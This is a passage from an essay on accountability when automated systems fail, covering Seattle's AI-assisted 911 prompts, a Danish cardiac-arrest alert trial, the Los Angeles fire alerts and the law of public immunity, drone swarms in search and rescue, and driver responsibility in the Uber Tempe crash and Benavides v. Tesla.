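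In 2019 a technology officer in the city government also warned the department that AI on medical calls could treat people unequally. The memo raised the possibility of bias based on accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). It recommended safeguards, including a plan for telling the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times article from November, reports that these recommendations apparently led to almost no action.

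Software that relies on how people talk may misjudge some callers. It may wrongly transcribe a caller with a strong accent, and someone whose illness or disability makes her speech slow and flat may sound calm in an emergency. The department has published no test of whether either makes a prompt more likely, so the evidence does not show that the bias exists. But the department knew of a risk and put the software on live calls four years later without a public response to it. In the stroke example, perhaps nobody at the vendor had thought to ask about slurred speech. The Seattle department has less of an excuse because someone had asked a similar question in writing.

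Experts have since called for the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. In the European Union, the AI Act classifies software that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk, so a department there will have to meet certain duties. In Seattle, whether those duties apply depends on how officials interpret a surveillance law.

The city has handled a less consequential Corti product more openly. Since the summer of 2026 the department has been planning a pilot of a note-taking app for ambulance crews. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes what the app does, what happens to the data and how crews must check the result. Crews tell patients about the transcription beforehand, and patients can refuse it. The crew's handwritten notes remain the authoritative record. The department could have published an assessment of the prompts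 and a notice on its website without delaying calls, even though dispatchers could hardly ask callers for consent in an emergency. Lombard has said that the department will be open about its use of AI from now on.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

Officials told the council committee in September that the University of Washington is evaluating the prompts. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI tools, reports that the university has given no results or timetable, and that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI.

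The city and the university have built a system that links 911 dispatch records to patients' medical outcomes, according to Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026). Researchers could use it to see whether patients whom dispatchers transferred to a nurse later needed emergency care. They would still need AMR's records to learn how long patients waited for ambulances that nurses ordered. The exemption in the contract predates the software and has nothing to do with AI, but it makes the software harder to evaluate.

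A comparison of calls before and after December 2023 would also leave doubts, since the number and kind of calls may have changed. Researchers could instead have the software analyse every call but show its prompt to the dispatcher in only a random half of them. Researchers in Copenhagen have already done this with a different kind of alert.

### The Danish trial of cardiac arrest alerts

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to start resuscitation before the ambulance arrives. Earlier Danish research had found that Corti's software detected cardiac arrest in emergency calls faster than dispatchers, but with more false alarms. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerts from such a system help dispatchers.

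The trial ran at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and followed the usual procedure without an alert for the rest.

| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
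| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. By the test that Bommasani and colleagues used for hiring rates, z is about 1.2. The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size, so it does not show that alerts are useless. If the difference is real, the alerts helped dispatchers recognise about eight more arrests among the 318, which would matter to those patients.

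The trial's design may explain the disappointing result. Only calls that the software flagged could receive an alert, and dispatchers already recognised nine out of ten arrests in those calls without help. That left only 32 of the 336 arrests in the group without alerts for an alert to catch. Across all confirmed arrests, the software alone detected 85 per cent and dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5 per cent, so poor software does not explain the result.

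Most alerts were also false alarms, as only one flagged call in eight turned out to be a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers therefore had good reason to doubt the alerts, and if they came to expect false alarms, they may have given too little weight to the correct ones. In the group with alerts, dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 of the 318 arrests.

The trial supports the broader finding that a person working with a more accurate machine does not reliably do as well as the machine alone. It also shows that a vendor's evidence about its software's accuracy cannot establish what happens when dispatchers use it. Sayre said in 2025 that Seattle had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls, but a rise in transfers does not show that the system can work.

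A false alarm in Copenhagen could lead the dispatcher to send more help than a caller needed, which takes time and money and may delay help for someone else, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle can lead the dispatcher to send too little. A prompt that reduces the response therefore needs stronger evidence than one that increases it, but Seattle began with less evidence than Copenhagen.

### Software that answers the phone

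Other American agencies let software talk to callers, but only on non-emergency lines. Craighead County, Arkansas, uses an AI agent nicknamed Lezle. In its first two months it took nearly 5,000 calls and handled more than half without a dispatcher, many of them about records or warrants. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that it cut dispatchers' non-emergency call load by that amount over 30 days.

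Early on, Lezle told some callers who reported car crashes to file a report online, but the county sends an officer to any car accident, according to dispatcher Terra Summers. Dispatchers could recognize the mistake from that rule and report it to administrators, who fix such problems themselves or pass them to the programmer. Seattle has no equally simple way to tell whether a caller belonged on the nurse line.

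Craighead County also has a safeguard for emergency calls to the wrong line. The software transfers callers to a dispatcher at once when it recognises words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". This works only if callers use the expected words. Someone who says that her husband has gone grey and won't wake up has used none of those three, so her safety depends on how well the software interprets what she does say.

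Snohomish County, north of Seattle, uses two systems from the company Aurelian, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One, Ava, answers non-emergency calls and has processed more than 200,000 since late 2024. When a reporter tested it by describing a car parked in a fire lane, it took the details and said a dispatcher would review the call. The other, Cora, assists with emergency calls, which people always answer. It does not speak to the caller, but marks off the information the dispatcher has collected to show what is missing.

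Cora's errors should be easier for an overseer to catch than those of Seattle's prompts. If it wrongly marks a question as unanswered, the dispatcher loses a few seconds asking again. If it wrongly marks one as answered, she may skip something important, but the recording will show that nobody asked. A recording of a Seattle call can show what the caller said and whether the dispatcher transferred him, but to learn whether the transfer harmed him, an investigator would have to ask AMR when the ambulance came.

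## Disaster warnings, evacuation plans and the legal immunity of public agencies

Unlike dispatchers, who handle one caller at a time, emergency planners make decisions for whole neighbourhoods, often before anyone knows whether the river will rise or the wind will shift. Software now helps them forecast floods and fires, draw evacuation zones, send alerts, distribute crews and search for survivors. People harmed by a late warning can seldom get compensation from the agency, because the law shields public bodies from liability for many of the decisions they make in an emergency.

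### Who sets the threshold

Every warning depends on a threshold, the level of danger at which somebody sends it. Forecasters describe the best choice with a simple rule called the cost-loss model:

Warn if p > C / L

People should act on a disaster warning when p > C/L, where p is the probability of the disaster, C is what it costs them to act, and L is the loss they would avoid by acting. Suppose evacuating a riverside district of 1,000 households costs each household $300 in lost wages, fuel and lodging, or $300,000 in total, and leaving before a flood would prevent $30 million of harm. The district should leave whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 1 per cent. When the probability is only just above that, about 99 warnings in 100 will be false alarms. The rule doesn't account for residents who stay home at the next warning because they have already left several times for nothing.

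Residents bear almost all the costs of both evacuation and flooding, while the official who sets the evacuation threshold mostly risks criticism. If she expects more criticism for an unnecessary evacuation than for a missed flood, she may wait until the probability of a flood reaches 20 per cent. At a forecast of 10 per cent, she would then expose residents to an expected loss of $3 million to save them $300,000 in evacuation costs.

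| Tool | Who chooses the threshold | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a late or missed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood and fire forecasts | Forecasters for the warning, local officials for an evacuation order | Residents who leave and businesses that close | Residents in the path |
| Evacuation-zone software | Planners who draw the zones and the commander who picks them | Residents who leave safe zones, and anyone stuck in their traffic | Residents of zones that nobody picked |
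| Allocation of crews and supplies | Developers who weight the data and the agency that adopts the result | Places that lose a crew | Places that the data underrate |
| Drone swarms in search | Developers who set how certain the software must be, and the mission commander | Rescuers sent to empty rubble, and survivors elsewhere | The survivor whom nobody found |
| Plans drafted by a language model | Whoever signs the plan, perhaps without noticing the figure | Residents who follow it | Residents who follow it |

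Earthquake alerts must go out too quickly for a person to approve them, so developers have to set the alert threshold and the checks in advance. After the system that the US Geological Survey runs with universities and local emergency services issued a false alert, five members of Congress demanded to know what caused it and what safeguards the programme had, according to an article posted by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office.

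Software that allocates emergency crews can make mistakes because of the data it uses. Duca, Russo and Sangermano (2024), in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Public Realm*, give the example of irregular migrants, who may be missing from official databases. A system that estimates how many people are in a damaged building may therefore overlook them and send the crew elsewhere. Duca and colleagues also see a possible advantage in such software, because an agency could set priorities centrally instead of leaving them to the beliefs of whoever is at the scene. If those priorities were written down, a council could at least question them before a disaster.

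An error in a plan drafted by a language model can stay hidden for years. Suppose a town's emergency manager asks a model for a flood plan, and the draft sets the evacuation threshold at a river level of 18 feet. That figure suits a town on a larger river, but here water enters houses at 14 feet. The manager has weeks to check the figure against local records, so it is fairer to hold her responsible than the call-taker who had four seconds. But the mistake may go unnoticed until the river passes 14 feet, and she may have left the job by then.

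### The alert that reached nearly ten million people

Los Angeles County used two products from the software company Genasys during the fires of January 2025. One divides the county into evacuation zones on a shared map, and the other sends messages to phones, including through IPAWS, the federal government's alerting system. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) explained that staff had previously drawn each target area by hand and moved files between several systems, which was slow and prone to errors. With the zones, commanders at a fire name the areas at risk, and staff at the county's emergency operations centre write and send the alert. People decide whom to evacuate and when, and use the software to carry out the decision.

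At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, staff sent an evacuation warning meant for the area around the Kenneth Fire, but it went to nearly 10 million people across the county. They cancelled it in less than three minutes and issued a correction 20 minutes later, but phones kept receiving alerts through the night. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes a staff message saying that they had no active alerts and that every attempt to stop the problem had failed.

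The explanation for the false alert changed over the following months. The next day, the county said the alert had been correctly targeted when it left the county's operations centre. Genasys then traced the fault to a version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. In May 2025, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* attributed the false alert to a software failure. The map of the target area had not reached IPAWS, which Genasys blamed on a network disruption, and the software did not warn staff that the map was missing. The county had thought the repeated alerts came from phone towers regaining power, but Garcia's investigation attributed them to overloaded networks, missing message identifiers and long alert durations.

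Genasys replied that this "wasn't a software failure" but a breakdown in connectivity during a crisis. Connectivity may have failed, but networks often fail in disasters, and a company that sells warning software has to plan for that. Genasys says it added checks within 48 hours, and the software now tells users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. Such a warning was evidently feasible and might have prevented the mistake.

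The county also had some responsibility as the deployer. Garcia's office criticised the alert's vague wording, which made it harder for people outside the danger area to tell that it did not apply to them. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, had not fully set up a certification programme for alerting software five years after Congress required one.

No outside investigator has publicly tested the vendor's explanation. Garcia's report suggested that McChrystal Group, a consulting firm reviewing the county's alerts, might look into it. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, the firm's 130-page report does not mention the error. One county official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, although the false alert reached people near both. The county returned to Genasys's alert software on 30 January 2025 and, in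 a bulletin of 2 December 2026, still directed residents to the company's zone map.

### The late alerts in west Altadena

The Eaton Fire started on the evening of 7 January, two days before the false alert. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. All but one of the dead were found in Altadena west of Lake Avenue, a historically Black part of the town. Los Angeles County's synopsis of the McChrystal review gives the following sequence of events.

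| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Winds ground the aircraft that could have tracked the fire |
| 7:26 p.m. | Commanders direct staff to send the first evacuation orders |
| Shortly before midnight | Fire staff in the field suggest evacuating the Altadena foothills, by their account; staff at the command post do not recall this |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
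| 2:18 a.m. | Fire staff report by radio that the fire appears to be moving west |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders request further alerts, including for west Altadena |
| 3:25 a.m. | The alerts go out |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Two and a half hours passed between the first confirmed building fire and the alert. The software can account for at most the last 25 minutes, and the synopsis does not show how much of that time staff spent writing the message. Genasys claims that its platform cut the county's average time from request to alert from 40 to 60 minutes down to six, and that this likely saved hundreds of lives, but it has published no evidence with the claim. Even a faster system could not have sent an alert before a commander requested one.

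There is no evidence that the zone boundary at Lake Avenue caused the delay, since the western zones were on the same map and anyone could have selected them. But the boundary may still have influenced decisions. Citygate Associates, a consulting firm that later reviewed the night, explained that planners had used long streets as boundaries where possible, and that Lake Avenue was a natural one. A commander working from the map might assume that the fire had not yet crossed such a street.

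McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found no single point of failure. It described unclear and contradictory policies on who could order an evacuation, separate technology in each department, and an emergency management office with only 37 full-time employees. According to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds 'no failure' by officials*, Citygate concluded in 2026 that there had been "no failure" to issue timely orders, because commanders could not see where the fire was going. Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, called Citygate's report another "slap in the face" and said that at some point people just want accountability.

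Neither review fully satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability. The county hired McChrystal, and its fire department hired Citygate. County agencies saw a draft of the McChrystal report, though an official said the agencies made no substantive changes. McChrystal stated that its work was neither an investigation nor a finding of legal liability. The state attorney general is more independent, and in February 2026 he opened an investigation into whether race, age or disability discrimination affected the response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California launches civil rights probe into botched evacuations in historically Black Altadena* (2026). The county says no review has found bias and that responders did their best in unprecedented conditions.

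Automated systems were therefore largely at fault for the false alert, which gets more attention as a failure of technology. The deaths, however, occurred in the area where the warning was late, and people were largely at fault for the late warnings.

### Why injured residents seldom recover

Suppose two women want compensation from the county. One burned her hands escaping from west Altadena at 3 a.m., before any alert. The other lives 40 miles from the Kenneth Fire and broke her hip on the stairs after receiving the mistaken warning to prepare to leave.

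People can sue American governments only as far as a statute or court decision allows. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits claims for negligence by federal employees but excludes those based on a "discretionary function". In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion applies only if the employee had a choice, rather than a specific rule to follow, and the choice was of a kind that involves policy considerations. California also protects officials who exercise discretion, and its emergency services law separately protects discretionary acts carried out under that law. The state generally protects public bodies from claims for injuries caused in fighting fires.

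The woman from Altadena would be challenging a decision about which zones to evacuate, the kind of decision these immunity rules protect most strongly. She might have a stronger case if the county had broken a mandatory duty, such as a rule that commanders must order an evacuation within 15 minutes of a confirmed building fire. But the reviewers found the policies unclear and contradictory, so she would struggle to identify such a duty. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to keep their thresholds vague, although clear ones would help commanders and residents.

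Many states also apply the public duty doctrine, under which an agency that owes a duty to the public at large does not owe it to any particular person. Courts make an exception if the agency had a special relationship with the victim. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman reported a burglar to an emergency operator, who told her that help would come right away. The police went to the wrong address, and the burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld an award against the authorities. Residents who receive a general alert, or no alert, have no such promise to rely on.

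As a third protection, claimants against emergency services must often prove gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness. California courts define this as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from how a reasonable person would act. A commander who misjudges a fire in darkness and smoke is unlikely to meet that definition, but one who received a confirmed report and went to sleep might. *Emergency manager sues LA County, alleging retaliation over Eaton Fire whistleblower complaints* (Stone, 2026) reports that an earlier whistleblower complaint alleged a county employee was asleep on the job during the fire. Even if this is true, it would help the woman from Altadena only if it delayed her alert.

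Injured residents have mostly pursued the electricity company Southern California Edison, whose transmission line may have started the fire. By January 2026 it faced 998 lawsuits from individuals and businesses and had offered $42.8 million to 95 claimants, according to KSL's *Southern California Edison sues Los Angeles County, others over Eaton Fire* (2026). In October 2026 a judge ruled that Edison must face trial on a central claim. Compensation from Edison, like the ambulance company's settlement with Pamela Hogan's estate in Seattle, would not require anyone to explain why help or a warning came late.

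Edison may get a court to decide the question. It has sued the county, Genasys and others, arguing that timely alerts would have prevented many of the losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison sues L.A. County and other agencies* (2026). Unlike most residents, the company can afford experts and years of litigation. But the county may claim immunity from Edison's suit too, and no court appears to have ruled on that yet.

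### Protecting a judgment or protecting a product

The best argument for immunity is that officials must choose a threshold for issuing warnings without knowing what will happen. If courts could make an agency pay for late warnings but not for false alarms, the agency would have a reason to warn at the slightest risk. Residents would evacuate repeatedly for nothing and then stop leaving. Judges and juries also know how a fire spread, which the commander did not know when deciding whether to order an evacuation. Taxpayers would also pay for any damages.

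*Brown v. United States* (1986) concerned fishermen who died in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast while one of its data buoys was broken. Their families won at trial, but a federal appeals court overturned the award because the government had discretion over how reliable a forecasting service to provide. The court also feared unlimited claims, since forecasts often turn out wrong.

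That argument does not fit the case of the woman who broke her hip. County staff had chosen an area to warn, and the system failed to limit the alert to that area. Nobody at the county had weighed the benefits of warning nearly 10 million people and decided to do it. The closer precedent is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a barge ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse's light allegedly failed. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to operate the lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the light working. By the same reasoning, the law could protect the choice of whom to warn without protecting a failure to carry out that choice.

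California law might still protect the county in her case, but that would not automatically protect Genasys. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had disclosed the dangers it knew of. A vendor that sells much the same product to many counties would struggle to meet the first condition. Congress has separately protected phone companies that carry wireless alerts. Vendors may also limit their liability by contract, and the woman would have to prove that the alert caused her fall.

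Vendors could reasonably object that one faulty alert might expose them to claims from millions of people, and that some vendors would leave a market where their products save lives. A legislature could address this by capping damages or requiring insurance. The objection does not justify complete immunity, because the vendor designs the checks and is usually the only party able to test them thoroughly.

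A default setting in purchased software is harder to classify. Suppose a county buys software that alerts officials when the probability of flooding reaches 20 per cent, and nobody there knows they can change that threshold. Under *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), federal courts ask whether a decision could involve policy considerations, even if the official never thought about them. That test could protect a threshold nobody consciously chose. In *Johnson v. State* (1968), California's Supreme Court required the government to show that an official had actually balanced the risks and advantages. The California test suits automated systems better, because an agency that wants protection has to find out what the threshold is.

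### Responsibility in drone swarms

Drone swarms put more software between a commander and the people in danger than the alerts in Los Angeles did. The drones in a swarm coordinate by following fairly simple local rules. In a search, software combines their camera and sensor data, marks possible survivors and may rank them for rescue. In a 2026 review of research on people who work with such swarms, Longo argues that the ranking already contains moral choices, because designers decide which signs of injury count and how certain a reading must be.

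The readings are still unreliable. Longo cites a 2023 study in which drones estimated heart rates with an average error of 14.3 beats per minute and produced no usable result in a third of recordings. Movement, clothing, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the measurements. Most tests have used healthy volunteers and simulated injuries. He therefore wants evaluators to report how many survivors were missed or given the wrong priority, as well as overall accuracy, because an average can hide poor readings for some people.

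If a survivor dies because the software ranked her too low, the designer, the data scientist, the testers and the operator can each blame someone else, as in the stroke case. Longo connects this to the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described, and he adopts two conditions for closing them. The swarm must respond to the facts and to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and at least one person or institution must understand what the swarm can do and accept responsibility for it. On this view, the swarm can search and map on its own, while people keep authority over whom to rescue first and how much danger rescuers should face.

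Longo then suggests assigning duties by role. Engineers would answer for how accurately the display shows uncertainty, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for objectives and acceptable risk, and managers for training and procedures. He also wants logs to record people's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Reviewers could then tell whether an operator was overloaded, broke a rule, or reasonably disagreed with it. Such a log in Altadena might have settled whether anyone suggested evacuating the foothills before midnight.

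His study is a selective literature review from a project that develops swarms. He offers the list of roles as an illustration, and no emergency service tested it in the study. The list's main weakness is that nearly all its checks, such as design reviews, mission debriefs and governance boards, would take place inside the organisations concerned. Longo argues separately that people ranked by a system should be able to contest its priorities, with help from intermediaries if necessary. Someone trapped under a building cannot do that during the rescue, so she or her family would need access to the logs afterwards.

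## Partly automated driving and the driver who must keep watch

The driver of a partly automated car can take over at any moment by braking or steering. Few of the recruiters and call-takers in the earlier examples had that much control over their software. But she has to notice the danger in time, after long stretches when nothing needed her attention. If the car hits someone, police and courts usually examine her conduct first, because watching the road was her task.

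### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering body that sets standards for vehicles, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2 the driver must watch the road, even though a Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car monitors the road and the driver may read or watch a video, but must take over when the car signals. At Levels 4 and 5 the car must drive without relying on her to take over, so taxis with no driver on board need at least Level 4.

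With ordinary cruise control, the driver still steers, so she has to watch the road to stay in her lane. When the car also keeps itself in its lane, she can look away for ten seconds and usually nothing happens. But SAE recommends that she keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road as if the system were off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She must pay as much attention as before, without the steering that used to keep her attentive.

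Drivers, like other overseers, monitor an automated system less well when it rarely makes errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) stressed this in its report on a fatal crash in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Improving a Level 2 system can therefore make its drivers less reliable.

It is harder to say how soon drivers' attention lapses. The operator in the Arizona crash, a trained professional, looked down for 26.5 seconds straight about 15 minutes after she reached public roads. The Florida court's order describes a private owner whose Tesla recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. Both drivers later hit someone, so they were probably less attentive than most, but their records show that attention can lapse within minutes.

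### How long it takes to take back control

Most measurements of takeover time concern cars that ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. The average across 520 cases from the literature was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 62 mph travels almost 250 feet. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds, and Liang and colleagues warn that results from simulators and real cars can differ substantially.

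The time drivers took also varied with traffic and age. In one study, younger drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added less than a fifth of a second. In another study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Suppose nine drivers take over in two seconds and a tenth needs twelve. The average is three seconds, but a car that allows three seconds will never give the tenth driver enough time. Real takeover times are similarly lopsided, according to Liang and colleagues. Allowing everyone more time doesn't solve this, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver needs in the current traffic and add a margin. A record of that prediction could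 also help a crash investigator see what the car maker expected of the driver.

These figures make the Level 2 driver's position look better than it is, because she often gets no request to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined everyday driving and found that many Level 2 interventions had no such request, so it had to time the driver's first action relative to the moment the system switched off. It also notes that a fast takeover is not necessarily safe, because the driver must understand the situation too.

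### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. Uber was developing a car that could drive itself, but during testing she had the same job as a Level 2 driver.

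The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
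| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed that she was still, then that she was travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It did not link an unknown object to the bicycle it identified a second later, so it missed that they were the same thing moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen such people, because it trained operators to expect them and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

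Uber had chosen the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second the operator received no alert, although Uber was relying on her to act. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even if hard braking would make the impact less severe. Vasquez therefore got her warning a fifth of a second before the collision, and the car was still traveling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

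The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the conditions on a test track and found that a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on, which showed that the two systems could run together.

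Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. That operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague who might notice if she used her phone.

Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in less than a year, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's test division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

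None of this excuses Vasquez. Records from a streaming service show that her phone played a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and she looked up from the last glance only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. That is close to the average takeover time in the research, so it leaves little room for a slow reaction. Earlier braking would at least have reduced the force of the impact.

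The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. That is plausible, but the programme began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached public roads, so that evening's drive had not made her complacent. Any complacency must have come from earlier shifts, which Uber could have checked on video.

### Who faced charges

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But the agency does not assign blame, and a federal statute bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors had to consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

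The prosecutor in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons for this conclusion. Since Uber was no longer a potential defendant, she sent the case back to Maricopa County.

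Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Her lawyer said that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, and that the television programme was playing on another phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's demands on her attention would have contributed to the crash, but because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested this claim.

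In one respect, Vasquez's case fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone better than the aviation cases do, because Uber, whose choices made the operator's lapse fatal, never had to defend them in a criminal court. Uber did explain itself to the NTSB, which could question but not punish it. The company also changed its software and went back to two operators before resuming testing.

In 2022 California prosecutors also charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light in December 2019 and two people died. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated system. The United Kingdom has since passed a law that will protect users of authorised self-driving cars from prosecution over how the car drives, but it would not cover a driver who must keep watch, as Vasquez and the California driver had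 to.

### The crash behind Benavides v. Tesla

In a criminal case, a court decides whether the driver did wrong, but in a product liability case it can also decide whether the maker did. George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help him with a 100-mile drive home. On 25 April he was using Autopilot on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph there, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph with the automatic steering still on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet, which hit the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

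According to the court's order, the car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but the car sounded no alarm and did not use its emergency brakes.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later accepted that it was his job to drive safely even with Autopilot on, that he knew the car would not stop at stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds. He had also believed that the car would not hit a parked vehicle.

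Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued McGee and settled with him, according to Fortune (2025). They also sued Tesla separately. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let them argue to a jury that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and had failed to warn drivers properly. She dismissed claims that this particular car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it. She held that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him the only person responsible, in part because he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

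In August 2025 the jury found McGee mainly responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $329 million, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. Tesla has to pay 33 per cent of the $129 million in compensation, or about $42.6 million, and all of the $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, for a total of about $243 million.

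McGee's share of the compensation would be about $86 million. Tesla does not owe that part, and few private drivers could pay it. The victims may therefore never receive most of the compensation the jury thought they were due, even though the jury decided who was responsible. The punitive damages may make up for this in practice, but they have a different purpose, and Tesla is contesting them.

### Warnings against design

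Tesla's defence is based on what McGee knew and did. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. The car reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel each time he turned on automatic steering, and 66 seconds before the crash it displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot and that McGee was overriding the system, according to WYSU (2025). In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) called him the sole cause. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, as Newsio (2025) reports.

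Some of the plaintiffs' witnesses supported this argument. One accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without it. The experts also agreed that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating.

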